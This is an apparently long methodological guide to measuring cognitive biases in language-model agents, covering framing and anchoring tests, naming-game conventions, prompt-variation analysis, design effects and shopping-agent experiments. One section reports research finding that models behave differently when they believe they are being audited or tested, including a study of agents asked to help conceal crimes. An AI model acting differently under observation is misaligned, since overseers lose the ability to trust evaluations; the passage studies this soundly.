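The re-run used Llama 3 70B and started from each of the 64 possible combinations of opinions, with ten runs of each. In the revised version, the agents had names and personalities, learned about one another through conversation, and described their opinions in their own words. Software then classified the descriptions as positive or negative. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

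The auditors also tested the changes separately. Conversation alone made almost no difference. Adding personalities lowered the share by 14 percentage points, and the change meant to keep agents unaware of the theory lowered it by 26 points, as much as the whole revision did.

However, that last change also hid who liked whom. An agent that doesn't know two of its friends are enemies has no imbalance to resolve, whether or not it knows Heider's theory. The 26-point drop could therefore come from missing information instead of reduced recognition. The auditors had used GPT-4o to screen out prompts that revealed the theory, but that screening doesn't show what Llama 3 recognised in either version.

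They also report that agents in the original version often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. But the agents explained their opinions after giving them, so they may have used the theory only to justify an opinion rather than to form it.

Balance also did not vanish, as the auditors said it did. If a group counts as balanced only when opinions are mutual, only 5 of the 64 combinations qualify (8%), so 34.4% is well above what random opinions would produce. This could reflect balance-seeking or just friendliness, since a group in which everybody likes everybody is balanced.

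The experimenter could also test two more versions of the prompt. One would add a sentence to the revised prompt stating who likes whom. If the balanced share returned to about 60%, missing information would explain most of the drop. The other would mention Heider's theory but still hide the relationships, which would show what effect mentioning the theory has by itself.

### The naming game

The longest dispute about recognition concerns the naming game, an experiment without a right answer. Members of a group work in pairs to try to agree on a name, with nobody in charge. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the game with four models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*.

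Software repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random, and each agent chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw its last five rounds, including what its partners had chosen. The prompt described a two-player game and did not mention a larger group. Even so, each group came to use a single letter, including groups of 200.

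Some letters won more often than others. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. Without memory of earlier rounds, Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is indistinguishable from an even split, but groups of these agents favoured M.

The difference appeared by an agent's third round. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 84.8% of cases. When the letters were swapped throughout this history, it chose Q in only 45.1% of cases. The two figures would have been equal if the model had treated the letters alike.

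Ashery and colleagues also took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always played the other one. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. The first is that a software rule cut an agent's vocabulary down to the last matching word, which would make repetition trivial. The published method does not fit this description well. Each prompt offered the full list of letters, and Llama 3.1 agents repeated a successful letter in 99.4% of cases, rather than the 100% a fixed rule would have produced.

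Barrie and Törnberg's second objection is that the models may have known how such games end. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what theory the game resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would develop. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted the final outcome. They conclude that an outside observer could not tell agents forming a convention from agents reproducing what they have read.

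The original researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). They asked models whether they were playing against one player or a population, and every model said one player. They also argued that if agents stuck to their first successful letter, as the models had recommended, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would not agree. Knowing the game also does not indicate which letter should win. If agents were following a script that ends in agreement, a committed minority should not be able to overturn that agreement.

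The argument about letters is the strongest of these. No textbook on coordination games predicts that Llama 3.1 will prefer M to Q, so recall of the literature cannot explain that preference. The preference may still come from the training data in some other way.

The argument about minorities is weaker. Matching what recent partners have played is a sensible strategy in a coordination game, and a model that knew the game well might do that when its partners changed.

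Barrie and Törnberg are right that agreement among the models does not show whether they used what they had read. But the models did not need to foresee the outcome to reach it. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaces live models with fixed probabilities of choosing each word after each possible history. The results closely match the live simulations, although no model is present to recognise the game. The probabilities came from the models, though, so they may reflect what the models had learned about coordination.

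The result is also less surprising than the word "spontaneous" suggests, because the prompt rewarded matching. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that researchers have known since the 1990s that such rewards produce conventions.

The claim that a collective bias can emerge from unbiased individuals also needs qualifying, because the agents were unbiased only when they had no memory. The gap between 84.8% and 45.1% is a bias in how a single agent responds to its history, and an experimenter could find it without simulating a group. In bias tests generally, an agent that looks neutral on its first answer may show a bias by its third.

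*In Search of Machine Normativity* reviews later work which found that the collective preference strengthens as groups grow. Above a certain size, every group that agrees settles on the same word. That size ranges from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

The defence based on equivalent letters does not extend to most bias tests. The naming game literature does not indicate which letter should win, whereas the framing literature reports which option people prefer under each wording. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that recognition may be a serious problem in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models attributed their choices to published research.

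### Noticing a test without recognising it

An agent may notice that it is being tested even if it doesn't recognise the particular experiment. Research reviewed in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* found that reasoning models refuse more requests when they believe they are being audited, and comply more when they think a situation is hypothetical. In a bias test, a suspicious agent might check its reasoning more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or treat the money and lives in the scenario as unreal.

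Asking an agent whether it recognises the experiment is unreliable. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether agents would help to conceal crimes, and added a sentence asking them to say whether they were in an evaluation or in real use. Claude Sonnet 4 consistently said that it was in an evaluation, and GPT-5.2 said so in 7 of 10 runs. But the transcripts showed that models took the added question as a sign of a test, so we cannot tell from their answers what they would have assumed without it. The PIMMUR probe has the same weakness.

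Searching the agent's own words avoids this problem but can miss a lot. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a search of 1,680 runs for phrases such as "this is a test". A broader list of words produced mostly false alarms, because "evaluator" and "simulation" also occurred in the tasks. The clear cases came mainly from Gemini Pro. Such a search cannot find suspicions that the agent did not write down or that are in reasoning the company encrypts, so finding no hits is weak evidence that the agent noticed nothing.

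A more informative experiment would vary how artificial the scenario looks. The city planner's agent could be given the same anchor in a bare question about bicycles and in an email with a deadline and an attached budget. If the anchoring effect differed, the bare question would be a poor guide to the agent's behaviour at work. The difference might be due to the agent recognising the test or to the extra text, but the company would know which version to trust.

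### Disguising a scenario

Gui and Toubia stated their manipulation openly, but most experimenters want to hide it. The easiest way is to keep the structure of an experiment and change its story. In a disguised version of the disease problem, a museum curator writes that a flood threatens 240 paintings. One plan will save exactly 60 of them. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 240 and a three-in-four chance of saving none. In the loss version, the first plan will lose exactly 180 paintings, and the second has a one-in-four chance of losing none and a three-in-four chance of losing all 240.

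Both plans still save 60 paintings on average, but the disease, the 600 people and the one-third chance are gone. The experimenter should then run the recognition probe on the new version in separate conversations, alongside some ordinary emails, to check whether the model still recognises the experiment.

If the aim is to compare agents with people, the new version also needs new human data, because people may care less about paintings than about lives. It is easier for a company to insert anchors or reframed figures into its own past invoices and requests, which are close to the agent's real work and seldom look like textbook problems.

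Changing only the wording of an experiment does little to disguise it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which examines exam questions, concludes that paraphrasing counters word-for-word memory, but that countering knowledge spread across many texts requires genuinely new material. The small changes Liu and colleagues found after rewording are therefore hard to interpret, because recall may have played no part or may have survived the rewording. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that even replacing the letters in the naming game with unusual symbols would hide the game, because the payoffs reveal its structure.

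Going further can change the task, as happened in the anchoring test with invented quantities, where the anchor was the only number available.

Barrie and Törnberg suggest using an entirely new game. Nobody has published results for it, so a model cannot recall them, but the researcher also has no existing human data to compare the model with. The researcher must recruit participants and show that the new game measures the intended behaviour. After publication, the game may enter the training data of later models, so keeping some versions private is sensible.

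### Indirect measures

The experimenter can also hide what is being measured. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests asking an agent to write about its colleagues instead of asking whether its opinion of a colleague is positive or negative. This gives the agent fewer clues to the theory being tested, but somebody must then code the text.

Direct questionnaires are especially easy for models to recognise. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) covers 21 models and four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall items, understood the scoring and could adjust their answers to reach a target score.

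However, an indirect measure can be just as familiar to a model. In a projective test, the participant interprets an ambiguous picture, and the researcher infers personality from the interpretation. *GenPT* (2026), which adapts such tests to language models, reports strong signs that Gemini already knew a classic test picture, so the adapted test needed new ones.

### Models that have never heard of Asch

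*The PIMMUR Principles* proposes ruling out recall by using models trained only on text from before 1930, which predates both Asch's 1951 experiment and the 1981 disease problem. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a current model to behave as if it were 1930 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, so this is no substitute for a model trained only on the older text.

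They used Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that its developers trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. Modern text-recognition software can insert present-day facts when it reads old pages, so the developers used older software. Researchers still have to test the finished chatbot for knowledge from 1930 or later, because its conversational training could introduce some.

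Talkie is large for a historical model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists others with between 0.34 and 7.24 billion parameters. But Talkie loses coherence in long exchanges more easily than current models, which would be a serious handicap in a group discussion with many rounds. Yakura and colleagues kept free conversation to a minor part of their experiment on how people respond to Talkie for this reason. Old texts are also a biased sample of how people behaved, as *Chronologic* (2026) notes, so Talkie cannot stand in for the people of 1930.

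If Talkie reliably showed a framing effect on the disease problem, and checks found no knowledge from after its cutoff date, this would mean that a language model can show the effect without having read about the experiment. Finding no effect would be much less informative, because Talkie might have misunderstood the question. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date. Neither result would tell us whether a current model, which has read about the disease problem many times, was recalling it.

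## Varying the prompt and analysing the results

An experimenter who removes leading instructions, balances the options and disguises the scenario may still have tested only one prompt. If that prompt gives a framing score of 30 points, another reasonable wording might have given 5 or −10.

*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) describes a result that changed direction with the wording of the rating scale. Models judged policy proposals on behalf of simulated citizens. When the scale had only numbers, the political divide among the simulated Chileans was the reverse of the real one. Adding words to the two ends of the scale moved the divide towards the human pattern in Chile, France and Brazil, whichever order the options were in.

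### Writing the prompts in advance

To test whether an effect depends on one wording, the experimenter lists every part of the prompt that could reasonably have been different, such as the instruction, the labels and the answer format, and writes several alternatives for each. An alternative is defensible if a competent researcher might have used it and a reviewer would have accepted it. Each wording needs a gain version and a loss version so that the experimenter can calculate a separate framing score for it.

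Varying the prompt need not take more runs than repeating one prompt. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which tests whether a model's political neutrality depends on the language of the prompt, builds each request from three phrases, each drawn from a set of five. This gives 125 possible prompts for each topic and side. For each combination of model, language and topic, the study uses 30 different prompts to generate 30 passages, where many experimenters would have run one prompt 30 times.

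The list of prompts should be final before the first run, because afterwards it is tempting to keep only those that worked. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) had nine models answer two psychological scales on behalf of 85 real people. He varied the temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic details and the number of questions per prompt, which gave 252 configurations. Those that ranked the participants accurately often did poorly at reproducing the spread of their answers or the correlation between the scales. A researcher could therefore report a success on one measure and leave out the others. The published version adds 66 ways of re-running an earlier simulation of survey respondents, across which the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

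### Specification curves

A specification is one complete set of choices. Specification-curve analysis runs all the defensible specifications, or a random sample if there are too many, and sorts the results from smallest to largest. The upper panel of the usual figure plots the sorted effects with their margins of error, and the lower panel marks the choices behind each effect. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) has a large example, which plots 4,392 analyses of the same survey data on immigration and welfare and marks seven kinds of choice in the lower panel.

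Here is a small invented curve for a framing test, turned on its side:

| Framing score | Instruction | Labels | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Polite | Letters | After reasoning |
| 1 | Blunt | Numbers | After reasoning |
| 2 | Polite | Numbers | After reasoning |
| 6 | Blunt | Letters | After reasoning |
| 19 | Polite | Numbers | Immediate |
| 22 | Blunt | Numbers | Immediate |
| 27 | Polite | Letters | Immediate |
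| 31 | Blunt | Letters | Immediate |

The framing effect is about 25 points when the agent replies immediately and close to zero when it reasons first. Seven of the eight scores are positive and the average of all eight is 13, but no prompt gave a score near 13. Reporting only the average would mislead readers about both cases by suggesting a modest, fairly reliable effect.

Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (2026), applied the method to simulated survey respondents. They combined six models with different personas, question framings, system-prompt tones, temperatures and numbers of worked examples in a grid of 2,592 cells. They analysed 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters.

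The partisan difference had the expected direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of specifications, depending on the question. A permutation test put the share that chance could produce near 49%. The direction therefore does not depend on a lucky choice of prompt. The size is less trustworthy, since the simulated partisan differences were 1.71 to 2.17 times the real ones on the questions that Crainic and colleagues consider well posed.

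To see which choices affected the results most, they computed η² (eta squared), the share of the total variance that goes with one choice. On gun control, question framing had an η² of 0.160, about 2.5 times the next largest, 0.065 for the choice of model. With none of the others above 0.065, all six choices together explain less than half of the variance on that question, at least if the specifications were reasonably balanced. The rest comes from particular combinations of choices and from chance, so fixing the framing alone would not have made the gun control results stable. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most.

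A specification curve describes results only for the prompts tested. If 95% of them show a bias, that doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the bias is real, because researchers chose the prompts and the prompts may share a flaw. For example, if they are all rewordings of the disease problem, a model that recognises one may recognise them all.

### Artefacts against the target

*The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a prompt's wording on the same scale as the effect of the thing under test, to see which is larger. The researchers gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The thing under test was the persona, because a personality test should distinguish between people, and they used five different ones. They also wrote five versions each of the persona's wording, the instruction, the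 questionnaire item and the option symbols, all meant to leave the meaning unchanged. Combining these in every possible way gave 5⁵, or 3,125, prompts per item.

They measured the distance between two sets of answer probabilities by how many scale points probability has to move to turn one set into the other. If a model always answers 3 under one prompt and always answers 4 under another, the distance is 1. On a standard personality questionnaire with a five-point scale, prompts that were supposed to mean the same thing produced answers that differed by between 0.50 and 1.05 points on average, depending on the model. Changing the instructions or option symbols usually shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the item.

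The main score is the artefact share:

artefact share = variation explained by the four incidental components ÷ (that variation + variation explained by the persona)

The persona explained more of the variation in larger models, but even at 14 billion parameters some items had an artefact share above 50%. Schwager and colleagues conclude that none of the models was robust enough for these tests.

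The 50% threshold is stricter than it sounds, because it compares the combined effect of four incidental components with the effect of the persona alone. If all five explained the same amount of variation, the artefact share would be 80%. If the persona explained 20% and each incidental component explained 6%, the persona would be by far the strongest influence, but the artefact share would still be 55%. The share also depends on the personas chosen. One is a 28-year-old who likes yoga and photography and puts off financial reviews, a description that gives little indication of many of the traits in the questionnaire. More clearly defined personas would have raised the persona's share without making the models any less sensitive to symbols.

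One rewording of that persona changes the meaning by turning the delayed reviews into "financial struggles". This probably did not affect the conclusion much, because persona wording was among the weakest influences. The restriction to small models with reasoning switched off matters more for anyone using a current frontier model.

### Prompt, model and chance

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) also measured how much chance contributed to the results. They asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times per model. Software counted the ideas and scored their originality.

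| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

A researcher who ran each prompt only once could not separate the last row from the others, and might wrongly attribute a third of the variation in the number of ideas to the prompt or the model.

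The 36.4% reflects more than sensitivity to trivial rewording. Some of the ten prompts only added spelling mistakes or reordered the information, but others told the model to be a creative person or to avoid obvious ideas, which was meant to raise originality. In a more extreme case, *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), the context in the prompt explained 88% to 96% of the variance in political positions and the model less than 3%, but the contexts were designed to span the political spectrum, as the paper acknowledges. Such percentages depend on the prompts and models chosen, so they do not carry over to another experiment.

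In a bias test, the experimenter should decompose the effect of the trigger rather than the raw answers, because a change to the prompt can shift the answers without changing the measured bias. For example, a wording that raises every estimate by ten points leaves the anchoring index unchanged. Similarly, a bolder persona could change the nurse's choices without changing the framing score.

### Why 1,000 answers can be worth 33

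Running a scenario 100 times costs little, and the resulting tables often look like those from a large human experiment. But Lin points out that repeated answers from one model are not independent in the way that different people's answers are. Counting them as participants makes the margins of error too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) compares the repeated answers to one person reading 40 sentences, which produces 40 observations from a single reader.

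The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (answers per scenario − 1) × intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that lies between scenarios. It is 0 when answers to the same scenario are no more alike than answers to different ones, and 1 when all answers to the same scenario are identical. With 10 scenarios, 100 samples each and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3, or 30.7. The 1,000 answers therefore carry about as much information as 1,000 / 30.7, or 33, independent ones.

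| Scenarios | Samples of each | Total answers | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 3.7 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 30.7 | 33 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Going from 10 to 100 samples per scenario costs ten times as much and adds almost no precision, because answers to the same scenario are not independent. With 10 scenarios, 100 samples each gives 1,000 answers. If half of them are the sure option, treating them all as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, when it should be about 17.

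Every sample counts in full if the question is only about those ten scenarios. For example, a company with ten standard purchase orders may need to know how its agent handles exactly those. A claim about framing in general needs more scenarios, and they have to be really different from one another. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), on illusions in the perception of time, has 6,684 pairs of scenarios made from 115 templates, so it calculates its margins of error with the template as the unit.

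The design effect in the table applies to a single average. A framing score compares two versions of the same scenarios, so if the sure option is always popular in one scenario, that popularity cancels out. Differences in the score between scenarios still matter. The simplest sound analysis is to compute one score per scenario and treat those scores as the data. If ten scores average 20 points with a standard deviation of 25, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 38, no matter how many answers went into them.

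### A mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model does the same job without reducing each scenario to one number. It estimates the average effect of the trigger and, at the same time, how much that effect varies across scenarios and wordings. For a framing test with ratings as answers, it could be:

rating = a + bF + (s₀ + s₁F) + (p₀ + p₁F) + e

F is 1 for the gain wording and 0 for the loss wording, a is the average rating under the loss wording, and b is the average framing effect. For each scenario, s₀ is how far its rating under the loss wording differs from a, and s₁ is how far its framing effect differs from b. p₀ and p₁ are the same differences for each version of the prompt, and e is the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. For a choice between two options, the right-hand side without e predicts the log-odds of choosing the sure option.

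The scenario and prompt terms are random effects, which means the analysis treats the tested scenarios and prompts as a sample from a larger set. The trigger is a fixed effect, since the experimenter wants to know about that trigger in particular. Scenarios, wordings and personas should usually be random effects, because the experimenter wants to generalise beyond the ones tested. Haase and colleagues connect failing to do this with the "fixed-effect fallacy", an old problem in psychology, where researchers tested a few words or pictures and drew conclusions about words or pictures in general. Rewordings of one scenario belong to that scenario, so the analysis should nest them within it, as *Brittlebench* (2026) does for rewordings of test questions.

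People often include the random intercept, s₀, but forget the random slope, s₁. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) studies whether agents on a simulated social network rate repeated statements differently from new ones. Its main model has random terms for the statement and the simulation, which is better than treating every rating as independent. But these terms only let the general level of the ratings vary, not the effect of repetition. If repetition raises the ratings of some statements much more than others, the margin of error around the average repetition effect will be too small.

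Whether to treat the language models as a random sample depends on how many are tested. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) re-ran its main analyses treating its six models this way, but warns that six are too few to estimate precisely how much models vary. With so few, it is better to report each model separately and make no claim about language models in general.

### People are sensitive to wording too

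Tversky and Kahneman's participants changed their choices because of a few words, and survey researchers have known for decades that the order of options affects answers. Holding prompt sensitivity against a model may therefore seem unfair, particularly if the model is supposed to simulate people.

*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) compared how changes to instructions affect people's and models' answers. Five open models and a group of online workers rated how offensive some texts were and classified the emotions in others. Each task had a base instruction and nine altered versions, and each worker saw only one version per task. The researchers measured how much the distribution of answers to each altered version differed from the distribution for the base version, with 0 meaning the two were identical.

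The average distance was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but these averages are hard to compare. There were ten human answers per text and 100 from each model, and small groups differ a lot by chance even with identical instructions. Giving the base instruction to a second group of workers would have shown how large those chance differences were. The standard deviation across versions is more informative. It was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the distance depended much more on the particular change for models than for people. On the offensiveness task, Mixtral's distance was 0.10 after a change of conjunction and 0.48 after the order of the labels was reversed, while the figures for people were 0.31 and 0.32.

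Eight of the 18 altered versions also changed people's answers significantly, including the reversed labels on the offensiveness task and the misspelled labels on the emotion task. New sets of labels had large effects on both people and models. Asking for careful answers affected people's emotion labels but hardly affected the models'. Some of the eight significant results may be false positives, because the tests pool answers across texts as if they were independent, although each worker judged about 20 texts.

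To simulate people, then, a researcher needs a model that reacts to the same changes as people do, and by about as much. Checking this requires human answers to the altered versions as well. People's sensitivity to wording doesn't justify testing a claim about the model itself with a single prompt. A human experiment with one wording has the same weakness, which is why psychologists repeat famous experiments with new materials.

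### Different experiments for the same bias

Rewording a scenario doesn't change its basic design. If an agent really tends to follow authority, for example, that tendency should also appear in a different experiment meant to measure it. Psychologists call this agreement between experiments convergence.

Liu, Shang and Jin (2025), in *CoBRA*, built it into a toolkit for setting an agent's biases to a chosen level. They adapted two classic experiments for each of four biases:

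| Bias | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Deference to authority | Milgram's obedience experiment; the Stanford prison experiment |
| Conformity | Asch's lines; hotel guests learning that most others reuse their towels |
| Confirmation bias | Wason's card-selection task; choosing which articles to read |
| Framing | The disease problem; a decision about insurance |

Each experiment has 15 to 75 prompts with five possible answers, scored from 0 to 4. The toolkit can change an agent's bias by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or fine-tuning the model. Liu and colleagues used the insurance decision to set the strength of the adjustment, then measured its effect on the disease problem. Across ten personas, the rank correlation between the two scores averaged 0.965 with one method of adjusting internal activity and 0.998 with another.

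These correlations are nearly perfect, but they show that changing the prompt moves both scores. Two tests can respond to the same change without measuring the same thing. The correlations also don't show whether agents that score high on one test score high on the other when the prompt isn't steering them.

Agreement was weaker for confirmation bias. Depending on the method, the rank correlation between the dial and the score averaged 0.79 to 0.99 for the choice of articles and 0.43 to 0.75 for the card task. The card task may require logic more than open-mindedness, in which case the two tasks would not measure the same thing in people either.

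The two framing tests have a more basic problem, which is that each shows the agent both descriptions at once, as rival options. In the disease problem, out of 600 people, "Program A" will save 200 and "Program B" will result in 400 deaths. The test has no gamble and no separate loss version, so it measures whether the agent prefers positive descriptions, not whether its choice changes between matched scenarios. Three of the five answer options express a preference for the positive description and none for the negative one. An agent that picked at random would score 2 out of 4 on average.

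A stronger test of convergence would measure framing in 20 or more different models without manipulating the agents, once with a choice between a sure option and a gamble and once with a budget to divide, and correlate the scores. Measuring another bias in the same formats also helps. If framing scores from a rating scale correlate more strongly with authority scores from a rating scale than with framing scores from a choice, the stronger correlation is probably due to the shared scale.

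### Reading the pattern

The table lists common patterns with the most likely explanation for each. Several explanations can apply at once, and the last column gives a check that would help tell them apart.

| Pattern of results | Likeliest explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The effect appears with nearly all wordings, in different experiments and answer formats, but not in the placebo condition | A bias that extends beyond the particular test | New scenarios close to the agent's real work |
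| It reverses when the options swap places or labels | A preference for a position or label | Full counterbalancing, with a baseline |
| The placebo produces as large a shift as the trigger | A reaction to any similar change in the text | Placebos that change one feature at a time |
| It disappears without one sentence or persona | A leading instruction, or an effect specific to that role | A neutral sentence of the same length |
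| It appears only in the textbook version or when the prompt names the experiment | Recognition | The same structure with a new story |
| It is clear across repeated runs but uncertain across scenarios | Too few scenarios | More scenarios with fewer samples of each |
| The average is near zero, but individual scenarios shift strongly in both directions | Opposite effects that cancel out | Separate results for each type of scenario |
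| There is no effect, and the control answers hardly vary | A question too easy, or an option too attractive, for the trigger to matter | Harder questions or more evenly matched options |
| It appears in one experiment but not in others for the same bias | A narrower tendency than the name of the bias suggests | The same answer format in every experiment |
| People show the same shift with the same wording | A human-like bias, or a reasonable reading of the text | Asking both groups what they took the text to mean |

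## Testing agents that buy and negotiate

Most of the tests described so far end with an answer, such as a letter, a rating or an estimate. When a test ends with an action, such as buying something or accepting an offer, the experimenter has more to control.

In a questionnaire, the model receives all the relevant text, but a shopping agent uses tools to search and open pages, so it decides what to read and may never see the text meant to trigger a bias. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* describes tasks in which agents paid to reveal information before choosing. Some models revealed nothing, while others revealed far too much at high cost. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, reports a similar test of eight models by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma. The agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price when their instructions were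 vague and inspecting a product had a cost. Skipping an inspection can be reasonable if it costs more than it is likely to save.

An agent makes several decisions in a row, and each one stays in its context, where it can influence the next. A whole shopping trip therefore counts as one observation, however many items the agent buys.

The shops and markets below all use simulated money. Real money might matter less to an agent than to a human participant, because the agent doesn't keep what it saves. Whether a purchase is good depends on the customer's instructions, which many experiments leave vague.

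### Groceries after a violent passage

In June 2026, Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues published a shopping experiment in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. According to SmarterArticles' *One Sad Paragraph* (2026), they had ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fill a grocery basket from a simulated Walmart catalogue on a budget of $27, $54 or $108. Before shopping, each agent read a passage about a car accident, an ambush, a natural disaster, an assault or military combat. The researchers ran every combination of model, budget and passage 50 times, for 2,250 runs. Another 450 runs used neutral passages, such as one about how a two-chamber legislature works.

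Each basket received a healthiness score from 0 to 1, which the agents were never told about. The violent passages lowered the score by 0.105 on average, ranging from 0.081 for the assault to 0.126 for the ambush. Neutral passages changed it by about 0.007. The effects of the violent passages ranged from 1.07 to 2.05 standard deviations.

SmarterArticles calls these numbers "almost embarrassing" by the standards of experimental psychology, but comparing them with human results is misleading, as it was for GPT-4o's essays about Putin, because repeated runs of one model vary much less than people do. The drop of about a tenth of the scale is easier to interpret. It appeared with all five violent passages and all three models, so it does not depend on one text.

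### A mood or a clue about the customer

Ben-Zion and colleagues describe the shift as consistent with people's tendency to choose more comfort food under stress. They do not claim that the models felt anything. A passage could work like a mood only in the sense that it changes unrelated decisions.

But the agent may have taken the passage as information about the customer. Someone who has just been in a car accident may not want to cook, and a household facing a natural disaster needs packaged food that keeps, so the agent could have chosen a less healthy basket to help. Comparing violent passages with neutral ones cannot separate these explanations, because a neutral passage, such as one about a legislature, doesn't indicate what food the customer might want or need.

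To test whether a violent passage changes the agent's purchases through inference or through a mood-like effect, a control can keep the passage the same and change only whom it concerns. One version of the prompt says that the customer wrote the passage this morning about their own day, and the other says that it comes from a novel the agent has just proofread for a different client. If only the customer's own story changes the basket, the agent is drawing an inference. If both versions change it equally, the passage is affecting an unrelated decision, as a mood would. It would also help to add a calm passage with similar practical implications, such as one about a customer who has moved house and has no working kitchen.

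Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, used emotional text that was irrelevant to the task. They asked their agents to imagine a scene that would provoke an emotion such as anger, then had them play the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychological test with four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money overall because of large penalties. The other two pay $50 per draw and make money overall. Over 100 draws, a player should learn to prefer the $50 decks.

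The induced emotion had no significant effect on average. In some combinations of model and agent design, anger made agents less sensitive to penalties or quicker to settle on a few decks, before they had explored enough. This fits the idea that a passage matters more when it seems relevant to the decision. But the main experiment used small open models with 18 runs per configuration, so it could have missed a moderate effect that larger models would show.

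Under either explanation, the grocery result gives companies a reason for caution. Ben-Zion and colleagues warn about an AI companion that supports a user with post-traumatic stress disorder and also does the shopping. The user may not want a conversation about trauma to determine what they eat. Starting each shopping task in a new conversation would prevent this, but the agent would lose useful information, such as an allergy the user had mentioned.

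### What a place in the top row is worth

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. The agent sees a screenshot and puts one product in the basket. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories, such as staplers and washing machines. On each page, they randomized the products' positions and tags and randomly adjusted their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews.

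They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model. It gives each product a score, U, by adding up weights for its position, tags, price and other features:

probability of choosing a product = exp(U) ÷ sum of exp(U) for all eight products

If the eight products were identical, each would have a 12.5% chance without any position effect. The published weights imply something quite different:

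| Model | Best position | Chance there | Worst position | Chance there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, any column but the first | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

The weights also show how much more a product in the top row could cost than one in the bottom row and still sell as well. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row has a weight of 1.224 and the logarithm of the price has a weight of −1.623, so the product could cost about 2.1 times as much, which is exp(1.224 ÷ 1.623). The figure is 1.9 times for GPT-4.1 and 1.17 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The larger figures are rough because a doubling may be outside the range of prices in the experiment.

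Favouring the top row could be reasonable, because shops often list popular products first. Gemini's preference for the third column over the second is harder to justify. Neither telling the agents to ignore position nor replacing the screenshot with a ranked text list removed the effect.

A shopping agent's preference for products in certain positions is a real fault, rather than the artefact it would be in a questionnaire, because the shop decides the order and sellers may pay for a good position. Experimenters should therefore report the preference as a finding, and also counterbalance the product order when measuring other effects. If the agent receives the products as a text list, its developer can shuffle the list before the model reads it. The model will still favour certain positions, but sellers will not be able to pay for them.

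Some of the tests had a correct choice. When the listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 points higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated one in 28.7% of trials. GPT-4.1 failed to choose a slightly cheaper listing about 9% of the time. The models made fewer of these errors when the differences were larger. The models are now more than a year old, and Allouah and colleagues found that a single update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so companies need to repeat such tests whenever the model changes.

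### Nudges and tie-breaks

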